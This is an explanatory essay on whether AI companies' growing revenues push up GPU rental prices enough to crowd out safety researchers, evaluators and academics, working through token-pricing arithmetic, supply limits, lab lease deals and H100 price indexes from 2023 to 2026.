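# Do Compute Prices Driven by AI Company Revenues Squeeze Out Safety and Academic Research?

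## What do AI safety researchers need compute for, and how do they get it?

AI companies need computing power to build and run their models, and researchers need it to study whether those models are safe. The companies earn more each year from every hour of computing, and because chips are scarce in the short run, the companies can bid up the price of computing. That may leave safety researchers and academics, whose work brings in little or no revenue, unable to afford the computing they need.

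The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the economic part of this argument in a 2026 essay, *why compute might get 10x more expensive*. His example of a use that higher prices would drive out is AI-generated short video, and he does not discuss research. Whether higher prices would also drive out safety research depends on what the researchers run, how they pay for it, and who else is waiting for the same machines.

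In AI, "compute" means computing power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for chips, software and data centres together. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer graphics, which suit AI because they carry out many calculations at once. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so eight GPUs running for ten hours use 80 GPU-hours.

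Researchers use GPUs to train models and to run them. In training, a model learns from data through repeated small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The cost of a GPU-hour depends heavily on the chip. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a large cloud provider, a company that rents out computers over the internet. Its price list, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, is due for revision in October 2026 and gives $1.48 an hour for an older Nvidia A100 in most US regions, $5.19 for an H100 (the usual point of comparison) and $14.04 for a recent B300.

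A small project needs few of these hours. The last round of experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) took about 45 H100-hours over 81 runs, which would cost about $234 at the AWS rate. Doubling the rate would raise the cost to $467, and hardly any research group would cancel the study over the difference. For a project a thousand times larger, the cost would rise from $234,000 to $467,000, and that increase could well determine whether the project goes ahead.

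### What each group runs

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the activity inside it. They run the model on chosen text, record the numbers that pass between its layers, and look for the parts responsible for a given answer. They often also train a second, smaller network, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to sort those recordings into recognisable concepts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) used four Quadro RTX 6000 workstation cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

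Larger models cost more to study. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), which traces the internal pathways behind individual answers, used machines without GPUs for GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small, older models. It used A100 GPUs for Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights.

Evaluators outside the company that built a model test what it can do and how it behaves. Nearly all their computing is inference, because they give the model tasks, record what it does and score the results. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, does this with agents, which are models that use software tools to work through long tasks step by step.

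Researchers can run some evaluations with almost no hardware of their own. The experiments in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) used one ordinary computer without a GPU and at most 1,196 model answers, not counting retries, all bought from commercial providers. Measuring the best a strong model can do takes more compute, because many models do better the longer they run. Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI says in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that accuracy on many tasks keeps improving as the tester spends more.

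Academics who work on safety do both kinds of research, and they also train and modify models to see how a behaviour arises. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) lists training large models, adapting existing ones, analysing them and probing them with questions among typical AI research jobs. Academics differ from the other two groups mainly in where they get their money and machines. They rely on grants, a university, and any public computers on which they are granted time.

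### Renting GPUs and buying tokens

A researcher can rent or own GPUs, or buy tokens from the company that runs the model. The choice often depends on the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), outsiders also need the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. With these, a researcher can run the model on any suitable GPU and examine its internals.

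Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning they stay on their owners' machines. Researchers send text in and get text back, usually through an API (a connection that lets one program use another), and can't see the steps in between. Interpretability researchers outside the companies therefore mostly need GPUs, while evaluators of the newest models mostly need tokens. Some projects need both. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) used open-weight models run on H100s and A100s, and paid access to OpenAI for the rest.

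The chip market sets the price of renting, and cloud providers sell the same hardware on different terms:

- **On-demand price.** The customer starts a machine at will and stops at will. AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options* describes payment by the second, with no commitment.
- **Contract price.** The customer reserves capacity for months or years and usually gets a lower rate in return. AWS offers terms of one or three years. It also sells short reservations of GPU clusters, at rates that it revises with supply and demand.
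- **Spot price.** The customer takes spare capacity that the provider can reclaim. The discount can reach 90 per cent of the on-demand price, according to AWS's *Best practices for Amazon EC2 Spot*, and the warning before an interruption is two minutes.

Spot machines work well for programs that save their progress and can restart, but much less well for long training runs on many linked GPUs, where losing one machine can halt the others.

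A laboratory that buys a GPU outright pays the market price once. Later increases in rental prices don't affect the laboratory until the card needs replacing or the project needs more computing power than the card provides.

The price of a token covers the company's compute and also its margin. If a GPU-hour costs *r*, a million tokens take *h* GPU-hours, and the company keeps a share *m* of the price as margin, then the price of a million tokens is

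*P = r × h / (1 − m)*.

Patel estimates that Anthropic's margin on its Fable models is probably more than 80 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newest of these models at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If the margin were exactly 80 per cent, compute would account for $8 of the $40 price for tokens written. If GPU rents then doubled, Anthropic could pass on only the added cost and charge $48, a rise of 20 per cent. It could also charge $80 to keep its 80 per cent margin, or hold the price at $40 and accept a margin of 60 per cent. If its engineers had meanwhile halved the GPU time per token, the compute cost would not have changed.

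Token prices and GPU rents have moved in opposite directions. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than Fable 5.1, yet Patel reports that spot rents for GPUs rose more than 40 per cent from their February low in the same year. An evaluator who looked only at GPU rents would have expected token prices to rise. Anthropic also charged half price on the 5.1 models for batch requests, where the customer agrees to wait for the answers.

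The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that it falls by a factor of about 3 to 1,000 a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. This helps researchers who can work with last year's abilities, but it helps less if their job is to test this year's best model, because they pay this year's price and the tasks take more tokens than the old ones did.

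### Where the compute comes from

Few researchers depend on a single source of compute. Gil and Jha describe academics who try out a method on their own laboratory's GPUs and then move to a larger campus machine. The same person may also use cloud credits and a company's API. Most of these sources do not charge a market hourly rate.

| Source | Does the researcher pay a market price? | What limits use |
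|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own GPUs | Once, at purchase | The number of cards, and colleagues who share them |
| Campus cluster | No | Allotted hours and a queue |
| National machine | No | A written application, then a queue |
| Commercial cloud or API | Yes | Budget, and free capacity in a shortage |
| Donated credits or tokens | No, until they run out | The donor's decision |
| Company partner's cluster | No | The partner's own needs and its rules on publishing |

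Laboratories put up with their own small machines because these are always available. AI researchers publish mostly at conferences with fixed deadlines, and Gil and Jha found that they distrust shared queues in the weeks before a deadline. Laboratories that own machines must also maintain them, and this work tends to fall on graduate students. Campus clusters typically offer a few hundred data-centre GPUs, often with long delays.

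To get an allocation, a grant of computing time on a national machine, researchers must apply and describe in advance what they will run. This is difficult for exploratory work, where one result determines the next experiment. In the United States, the main routes are the ACCESS programme and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Some European countries have publicly funded academic clouds, such as SURF in the Netherlands, which *PRAISE* (2026) recommends to eligible scientists as a possibly cheaper and safer alternative to commercial providers.

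Researchers can use the commercial cloud without applying for access, but many grants don't include the money to pay for it. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) calls public cloud computing "prohibitively expensive" for leading-edge research and adds that grants seldom have a budget line for API fees. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers cited in Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), 85 per cent had no cloud budget, and researchers who buy no cloud time do not face higher bills when cloud prices rise.

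Gifts and partnerships can provide a lot of compute. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses free tokens from them, in amounts it describes as significant. According to Gil and Jha, a student intern or visiting professor at Google, Meta or Nvidia may get time on a cluster of hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, but the company might not let them publish the results.

### Crowding out by price and by priority

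Crowding out means losing access to something because other people take it. It can happen by price, when others pay more, as when a family leaves a neighbourhood because newcomers offered the landlord a higher rent. It can also happen by priority, when others go first regardless of what anyone pays. For example, a patient with a sprained wrist may wait all evening in an emergency department because ambulances keep arriving.

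A shortage at AWS can lead to higher prices for some customers and unavailable machines for others. AWS adjusts its spot price gradually as supply and demand change, so spot customers pay more during a shortage. Its on-demand price is static, and when the machines run out, on-demand customers get an "insufficient capacity" error, according to AWS's *Spot Instances*. A researcher then can't get a GPU at the listed price, so a chart of on-demand prices can make a shortage look milder than it is. Spot customers also have lower priority than others, since AWS takes their machines back when it needs them.

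Sellers of AI services used both prices and quotas to ration usage during the shortage of spring 2026. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that OpenAI began charging business users of its coding tool by the token. Windsurf, another coding tool, introduced daily and weekly quotas and sold extra usage. Anthropic adjusted its session limits and temporarily doubled the allowance during off-peak hours.

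High market prices can also affect researchers who never see them. A university with a fixed equipment budget buys fewer GPUs when each one costs more, so its researchers wait longer for their turn. Dollar-denominated credits also buy less when prices rise. A gift of $10,000 buys about 1,900 H100-hours at $5.19 per hour and half as many if the rate doubles. A gift measured in GPU-hours doesn't shrink, but the company that makes it gives up more revenue per hour and may give less next time.

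The obstacle was price if a larger grant would have solved the problem, and priority if the machine was full of other people's work and no payment would have moved the researcher up the queue. Researchers can also be excluded for reasons unrelated to scarce chips. For example, an interpretability researcher who wants the weights of a closed model cannot get them from any cloud provider, regardless of budget or computing time.

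Outside evaluators face all of these at once. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes security tests that are becoming too expensive to build because they use so much compute. It also describes testers who share one API connection and soon reach its usage cap, and others who get days with an unreleased model instead of the weeks they once had. Cheaper GPUs would lower the cost of the tests and might loosen the cap, but they would not lengthen the testing period, which the company sets. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that all three problems seem to arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

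## Why would AI companies' revenues set the price researchers pay?

AI companies' revenues can hurt researchers only if what a company earns from a GPU-hour raises what other people pay for one. Patel argues that this will happen, starting from two growth rates. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have increased their compute about threefold a year. If both trends continued, Anthropic would be earning about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Patel does not predict that revenue, but asks what would have to be true if Anthropic reached it.

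Each unit of compute would have to bring in far more money, and Patel sees three ways for that to happen. The labs could keep a larger margin. Compute could cost more, with customers paying the difference. Or the labs could use more of their compute for inference, which customers pay for, and less for training and research.

### Working the numbers

The formula for the price of a token in the previous section extends to a whole company:

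*revenue = compute × inference share × cost per hour ÷ (1 − margin)*

The margin counts only the compute that serves customers as a cost. A lab that rents 1,000 GPU-hours at $3 each and uses half of them for inference spends $1,500 on serving customers. If its margin is 80 per cent, that $1,500 is a fifth of its revenue, so its revenue is $7,500.

The formula holds by definition. If revenue rises tenfold and compute threefold, the other terms together must account for the remaining factor of 10 ÷ 3, or 3.33. The table starts from a margin of 80 per cent and an inference share of 50 per cent, both close to Patel's estimates.

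| What changes | Inference share | Margin | Price of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 50% | 80% | × 3.33 |
| Margin only | 50% | 80% → 94% | unchanged |
| All compute goes to inference | 50% → 100% | 80% | × 1.67 |
| Some of each | 50% → 60% | 80% → 88% | × 1.67 |
| Labs shift towards research | 50% → 40% | 80% | × 4.17 |

Patel finds margins of around 95% hard to believe, because a lab's margin depends on how far its model is ahead of the next best one. Labs also don't want to move much more compute to inference, since they want the revenue to pay for training better models. So Patel expects a good part of the adjustment to come from higher compute prices.

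The factor of 3.33 is less certain than it looks. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Dwarkesh Patel said frontier compute was growing four to five times a year, measured in calculations performed. At that rate, a tenfold rise in revenue gives a factor of only 2 to 2.5.

Revenue growth has slowed as well. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But its revenue grew 47 per cent over that quarter, down from 144 per cent in the quarter before. Four quarters at 47 per cent would multiply revenue by about 4.6. If compute grew threefold over the same period, revenue per unit of compute would rise by a factor of about 1.55, and if compute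 grew four- to fivefold, there would be almost no increase. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks revenue growth will probably pick up again in the fourth quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

Anthropic's accounts provide a check on the remaining terms, the inference share and the margin. Anthropic's exact values for these are unknown, but revenue divided by total spending on compute equals the inference share divided by (1 − margin), so this ratio shows their combined effect. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about two dollars per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 cents a year later. The ratio rose from 0.5 to 1.8, a factor of 3.6. That is slightly more than the 3.33 that Patel's growth rates require, so a year of such growth could have happened without any rise in the price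 of compute.

In the next quarter, by contrast, spending on compute rose 77 per cent while revenue rose 47 per cent. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that compute spending rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic attributes the increase to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which it says "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments". Some of the increase may also come from a shift of compute from customers to research, which Dylan Patel believes is under way. Still, this is what we would expect from Patel's argument once a lab's margin stops rising: demand exceeds the compute the lab has reserved, and the lab pays a premium for more.

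### Why the chips can't simply multiply

If a lab's GPU-hours earn three times as much, the lab might keep the extra money, since the identity doesn't require it to share the gains with chip owners. Higher revenue raises the price of compute only when supply responds slowly and buyers compete for existing capacity.

On supply, Patel breaks the threefold yearly growth in AI compute into three parts: 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8, which comes to about 3.

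- **1.4 from better chips.** Each generation does more calculation on the same area of silicon.
- **1.2 from new factories.** Chip makers print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and Patel expects the supply of these machines to limit new factories until at least 2030.
- **1.8 from other products.** AI chips take over factory capacity that used to make chips for phones and other devices.

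The third part, AI's growing share of chip output, will run out first. Patel expects AI's share of the output of N3, an advanced manufacturing process of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, to rise from 60 to 86 per cent by the end of 2027. Even if AI then took the rest, its supply would grow by only another 16 per cent. After that, better chips and new factories would together multiply compute by about 1.7 a year (1.4 × 1.2).

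Investment should eventually loosen these limits. Dwarkesh Patel estimated in the interview that about $6 billion invested in chip factories yields an extra gigawatt of AI chips every year, and a leading lab can earn many times that sum from a gigawatt. Dylan Patel agreed that suppliers will expand, but said that the signal to do so takes a long time to reach the far end of the supply chain. Carl Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for EUV machines, had only recently accepted that it would need to make enough for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Dylan Patel does not expect a crash programme in 2026, 2027 or 2028.

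Investors have their own reasons to hold back. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that nobody knows what a much larger investment would return, and that a mistake costs more as the investment grows. The second phase of Colossus, a data centre complex in Memphis, already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware.

### How a rich bidder moves the price

In a hypothetical market with 100 GPUs, a lab that earns $28 an hour from each GPU wants 10 of them. Ordinary businesses that earn $3 an hour from each want 80, and researchers whose grants allow $2 an hour want the last 10. At a price of $2 an hour, everyone gets the GPUs they want.

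A year later the lab wants 40 GPUs. Buyers now want 130 in total, so the price rises until enough of them drop out. The researchers drop out just above $2. The lab and the businesses still want 120 between them, so the price rises to $3, where some of the businesses drop out too. The lab also pays $3, although it would have paid $28.

Researchers can lose their GPUs long before the price gets near what a lab could afford. The price depends on the last buyers to drop out, so it would rise far above $3 only if the labs wanted nearly all the GPUs or the businesses also learned to earn more from them.

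How much compute the labs want therefore matters as much as how much they earn. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30 per cent of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50 per cent in 2027. He says compute typically costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt of data centre power, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. He thinks the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70 or 80 per cent of new compute in 2028. But he expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million at the end of 2027, because builders usually need a signed customer before they can borrow, so they have to agree a price early.

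These figures are easier to compare as hourly rates. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* counts about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in a 50-megawatt cluster, or 480 per megawatt. At that ratio, $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt is roughly $2.40 to $3.60 per GPU-hour, and $20 million is about $4.80. Even Dylan Patel, one of the more bullish analysts of AI demand, expects most prices to rise by a third, or at most to double, by the end of 2027, well short of the multiple of 3.33 in the table.

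It could also be a few years before the labs' growth leaves other users with less compute than those users have now. Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the interview that the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts, roughly doubles each year while the frontier labs' compute triples. If the labs start with 30 gigawatts out of 100, they have 90 out of 200 after one year and 270 out of 400 after two. Everyone else's compute still grows, though more slowly each year, from 70 gigawatts to 110 and then 130. The trend has to break by the third year, when the labs would need 810 gigawatts out of 800. Even before then, other users may face higher prices if their demand grows faster than the compute left for them.

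### The $28 ceiling and the SpaceX lease

Patel bases an upper limit on the H100's rental price on a software engineer's pay. If a single H100 could run a model that did the whole job of an engineer who costs $250,000 a year, the chip could rent for up to that much, or about $28.50 an hour. Patel calls this 15 times the spot price, which implies a spot price of about $1.90 an hour. It is only 5.5 times the $5.19 an hour that AWS charges for a short H100 reservation.

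The limit assumes that the chip does paid work every hour of the year and that its owner gets all the value of that work, leaving none for the lab or its customers. It also assumes that engineers' pay does not fall after millions of AI engineers join the workforce. Patel defends this last assumption by comparing the change to skilled immigration, which economists generally think does not lower wages in the long run, but he concedes that a change this large and fast might be different. If pay fell to $50,000 a year, the limit would be $5.71 an hour, barely above AWS's current rate.

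Patel's best evidence that prices are already moving is Google's deal to rent computers from SpaceX. SpaceX acquired the AI company xAI, with its Colossus data centres, in February 2026 and now rents out computers that it isn't using. According to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact*, Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with other processors, memory and related components. At about 730 hours a month, that is $11.46 per GPU-hour. Patel rounds the monthly payment to $900 million and estimates that the price is about twice the spot rate for the same chips, which are newer and faster than the H100.

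In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay the same seller $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is $5.27 per GPU-hour, less than half the rate Google agreed to pay a few weeks later. The two leases may cover different mixes of chips, so the gap does not show that the price doubled in between.

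Google was also paying for speed. The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google* reports that Google described the lease as short-term "bridge capacity" for one of its business products. It also reports that Google owns about 5 per cent of SpaceX, which was about to go public. An analyst at the rating agency Moody's told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can charge a premium to customers who need computing power immediately. The lease is good evidence that a wealthy buyer in a hurry will pay twice the usual rate for 110,000 GPUs at once, but much weaker evidence of what a university pays for eight H100s.

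### Are labs and universities in the same market?

Labs get much of their compute under long contracts. Zinner reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by 2033 and $110.0 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. But Anthropic, at least, also buys a great deal of compute at current prices, so it may still affect what other people pay today. In its third quarter, short-term compute accounted for $5.0 billion, about half, of its $9.9 billion spending on compute and infrastructure.

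Long contracts can make things worse for other users by shrinking the pool of GPUs left to rent. If AI labs hold 70 of every 100 GPUs and take 7 more, their supply grows by 10 per cent, but other users lose 7 of their 30, or 23 per cent.

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market into three parts. Spot, on-demand and other rentals of under three months are largely leftover capacity, and a researcher who needs a few GPUs for a week will look there. Contracts of three months to about three years serve AI start-ups and smaller labs. Most contracts of four or five years are with the large labs, which reserve tens of thousands of GPUs at a time. These labs can't do much of their work on spot machines, because they have to protect their models and their customers' data and need many GPUs linked together.

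A large lab and a graduate student therefore seldom bid for the same offer, but a GPU's owner can often choose which of them to serve. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis found that large labs were also signing shorter contracts and renewing their existing H100 clusters, so those chips did not return to the market. Some of the largest specialist GPU clouds had stopped renting out single servers. Owners like a five-year contract with a lab partly because they can borrow against it, and no research group can offer them such a contract.

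SemiAnalysis knows this market well because it arranges GPU rentals, and it also sells price data to investors. Its report and Dylan Patel's forecasts come from the same firm, so they should not count as two independent sources.

Universities that buy GPUs outright also face higher prices. Dylan Patel expects chip and memory makers to raise their prices when they see what labs will pay for finished data centres, and memory makers have done so quickly. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised AI server prices early in 2026 by much more than the price of the parts had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or dropped new data centres, which left fewer GPUs to rent.

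### Cheap rivals

Open-weight models limit what the labs can charge. Anyone with suitable GPUs can download Kimi, a strong Chinese model, and sell access to it, and a lab that charges far more for similar work will lose customers. A lab with a thinner margin can't bid as high for compute. So far the effect on Anthropic looks small. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports, which is 3.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue.

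But open-weight models need GPUs too. According to Dylan Patel, a company that rents a rack of GB300s and sells answers from Kimi, an open-weight model, already earns more than the compute costs. Such companies will rent the GPUs that the labs leave idle, so rents can't stay far below what this business earns. If open-weight models caught up with the labs' best, the labs would lose much of their margin, but researchers would still compete for GPUs with everyone who serves those models.

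Patel also thinks that expensive compute would help the best models compete with cheaper ones. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect. Adding the same cost to a good product and a poor one makes the good one cheaper relative to the poor one. Suppose an hour of a strong model costs $6, made up of $2 for compute and $4 for the lab's profit, and an hour of a weak model costs $3, made up of $2 and $1. The strong model costs twice as much. If compute rises to $20, the prices become $24 and $21, and the strong model costs only 14 per cent more. A weak model may also need more hours to finish the same task.

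A lab can take advantage of this only if it sells its best model. Dylan Patel notes that labs sometimes hold models back for safety reasons, and that regulators may make them do so more often. Competitors then have time to catch up, and the lab earns less from each megawatt. Holding models back would therefore also ease the pressure on compute prices.

### Could there be a glut instead?

Predictions of scarcity have often failed, and Patel raises the best-known example himself. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would cost more in 1990. It cost less, and economists often cite the result as proof that high prices lead people to produce more and find substitutes. Patel argues that compute differs from metals because its supply responds more slowly to a jump in demand and it has fewer substitutes. He adds that Ehrlich would have won the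 same bet in some other decades.

The history of computing fits Patel's claim less well. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* recounts the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the cost of computing, after inflation, fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006, an average fall of more than a third every year. It would be surprising if that trend had ended for good, and Patel himself expects compute to become cheap again once robots can build chips and data centres. His claim is about the next few years, but that is long enough to cover a whole grant or doctorate.

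Epoch AI adds that the share of the economy spent on computers rose as computing became cheaper. More efficient chips and models may therefore create new demand for compute instead of relieving the shortage, which weakens the comparison with metals.

SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that shares in GPU cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius were near the bottom of their recent range because investors still expected an eventual oversupply of compute. In 2025, most people in the industry had made a similar forecast, that H100 rents would fall when Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, but rents rose instead. SemiAnalysis expected rents to keep rising, though it said much depended on how many new chips arrived during 2026 and how fast the labs' revenue grew.

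A glut would most likely start with a slowdown in demand. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Anthropic owes its suppliers billions while its own customers can leave at any time. If sales slowed, Anthropic would still have to pay under most of its long contracts, so it would presumably cancel what it could. The SpaceX agreements are the obvious candidates, since either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027, and Anthropic already plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Hundreds of thousands of GPUs could then return to the market within months. Google showed no sign of cutting back in late November 2026, when Elon Musk said it wanted more of SpaceX's compute (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*), though Musk runs SpaceX and has an incentive to say so.

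Supply could also fall short. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $214 billion of the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend is in deals that can still be cancelled or that depend on suppliers first finding money, sites or permits. If many of those deals fell through, Anthropic would have to look for replacements in the same market as everyone else.

### From a lab's revenue to a university's bill

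Under Patel's mechanism, higher lab revenue raises the price a university pays only if four conditions hold. Labs must keep earning more from each hour of compute, which Anthropic's third quarter leaves in doubt. They must compete hard enough that chip owners get part of the gain, as SpaceX did. Supply must stay tight for the length of a research project, which is plausible if, as Patel expects, EUV machines hold back new factories until at least 2030. Finally, labs or the businesses they outbid must take GPUs that small customers would otherwise have rented, which SemiAnalysis saw happening in 2026.

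Finally, higher market prices affect a university only if it pays them, and often it doesn't. A department might rent a tenth of its compute from a commercial cloud and do the rest on machines it already owns. If rents doubled, the top of the range that Dylan Patel's forecast implies, the department's total compute costs would rise by about 10 per cent. The costs of a small nonprofit that rents all its GPUs would double.

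## How much has the price of compute risen?

Most reported increases in the price of an H100-hour since late 2025 are between 15 and 40 per cent. That is a real cost to a nonprofit that rents all its GPUs, but far less than the tenfold rise in the title of Dwarkesh Patel's essay. Rents had fallen for two years before these increases, and in spring 2026 a one-year contract still cost less than in 2023.

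### From the 2023 shortage to the 2026 rise

*$2 H100s* (Cheah, 2024) reports that an H100 rented for about $8 an hour in 2023, if a customer could find one. By October 2024, seven resale markets rented them for less than $2 an hour. Those are the extremes, and average prices fell less steeply. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that Silicon Data's H100 rental index fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. AWS cut its on-demand H100 price by about 44 per cent that month.

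SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* comes with the longest price record that separates the types of rental. The record's ranges leave out the lowest 25% and highest 25% of prices.

| Period | Composite (spot, on-demand and contract) | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | $6.62 | no figure | $2.65–3.30 |
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
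| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | no figure | sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

The best-known figures for the 2026 rise are SemiAnalysis's prices for one-year contracts. The midpoint of its price range rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Nearly all of the increase came after December, when the midpoint was $1.73. The March midpoint was still 23 per cent below the $3.05 of the first half of 2023, when the chip was new.

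The gap between hourly and contract prices has narrowed since late 2023. At that time the composite price was more than twice the midpoint for a one-year contract, so buyers who could commit for a year avoided most of the shortage's effect on prices. By March 2026 the composite was only a fifth higher than the one-year midpoint. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some long contracts cost more than on-demand rental, because companies would pay extra to be sure of having GPUs later.

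Short-term prices swung widely over the rest of 2026. Ornn, a platform for trading compute, publishes an hourly rental price for the H100, which should be compared with spot and on-demand prices rather than contract prices. It reached a record of $2.94 on 25 May and then fell by 3 to 9 per cent, according to Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that it rose 22 per cent in a month, from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 on 7 September. Over those 30 days it ranged from about $2.50 to more than $3. Swings within a month were about as large as most of the increases over a year, so a single day's price is weak evidence of the trend.

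### List prices in autumn 2026

Several sellers raised their published prices between August and October 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) uses prices checked against the sellers' own lists on 10 October.

| Seller and product | Type | Earlier price | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Capacity Blocks, US | Short prepaid contract | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 | +15% |
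| Runpod Secure Cloud | On-demand | $3.29 (August 2026) | $3.99 | +21% |
| Nebius | On-demand | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 | +17% |
| Lambda, eight-GPU machine | On-demand | $2.99 (2025) | $3.99 | +33% |
| CoreWeave, eight-GPU machine | On-demand | $6.16 (2025) | $6.16 | none |
| Azure, one-GPU machine | On-demand | $6.98 (March 2024) | $6.98 | none |

AWS's increase was larger outside the United States. It charged $4.72 per H100-hour there in August and $5.97 everywhere in October, a rise of 26 per cent. Lambda's increase may have happened earlier than the others, because the comparison starts from a price recorded in 2025.

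Some sellers left their prices alone. Azure, which was already expensive, never made the cuts that AWS made in 2025, and it charges $12.29 per GPU-hour for its eight-GPU machine. Runpod's Community Cloud, where independent hosts supply the hardware, rents one version of the H100 for $1.99 per GPU-hour, the same as in 2025. The highest list price in the comparison is more than six times the lowest.

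Prices differ almost as much within one company. On the day of the check, Azure's one-GPU machine cost $6.98 on demand and $1.29 as a spot machine. A researcher whose program tolerates interruptions could have paid less than a fifth of the on-demand price if a spot machine was available. Switching to another seller or type of rental can therefore save a research group far more than the 2026 price increases cost it.

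The cheap offers do not suit every project. IntuitionLabs found single H100s on the marketplace Vast.ai from about $1.68 an hour, but the host was unverified, which rules that offer out for confidential data. Training across many GPUs needs fast connections between machines, and sellers charge for those. Lambda rents one H100 for $4.29 an hour but charges $5.54 to $6.16 per GPU-hour for its linked clusters of 16 or more.

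Prices also showed signs of falling by the end of November. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 and that Anthropic was returning chips. Parekh adds that new American limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres could free more capacity for American labs. Around the same time, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that, according to brokers, some AI start-ups had reserved too much capacity. Chips that large customers give up can later go to small customers.

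### Why the indexes disagree

From October 2025 to March 2026, SemiAnalysis's one-year contract price rose 38 per cent, while its composite index fell from $2.84 to $2.80. Both can be correct because the two series measure different things.

Buyers and sellers negotiate contract prices in private, so for the contract series SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 of them every month. It checks their answers against actual deals, some of which it arranged itself. For the composite, SemiAnalysis collects prices every hour from large clouds, specialist GPU clouds and marketplaces, and combines them with its survey, giving the large clouds the most weight. It also rejects implausible price jumps, temporarily fills gaps with the last known price, and blends in each new survey result gradually.

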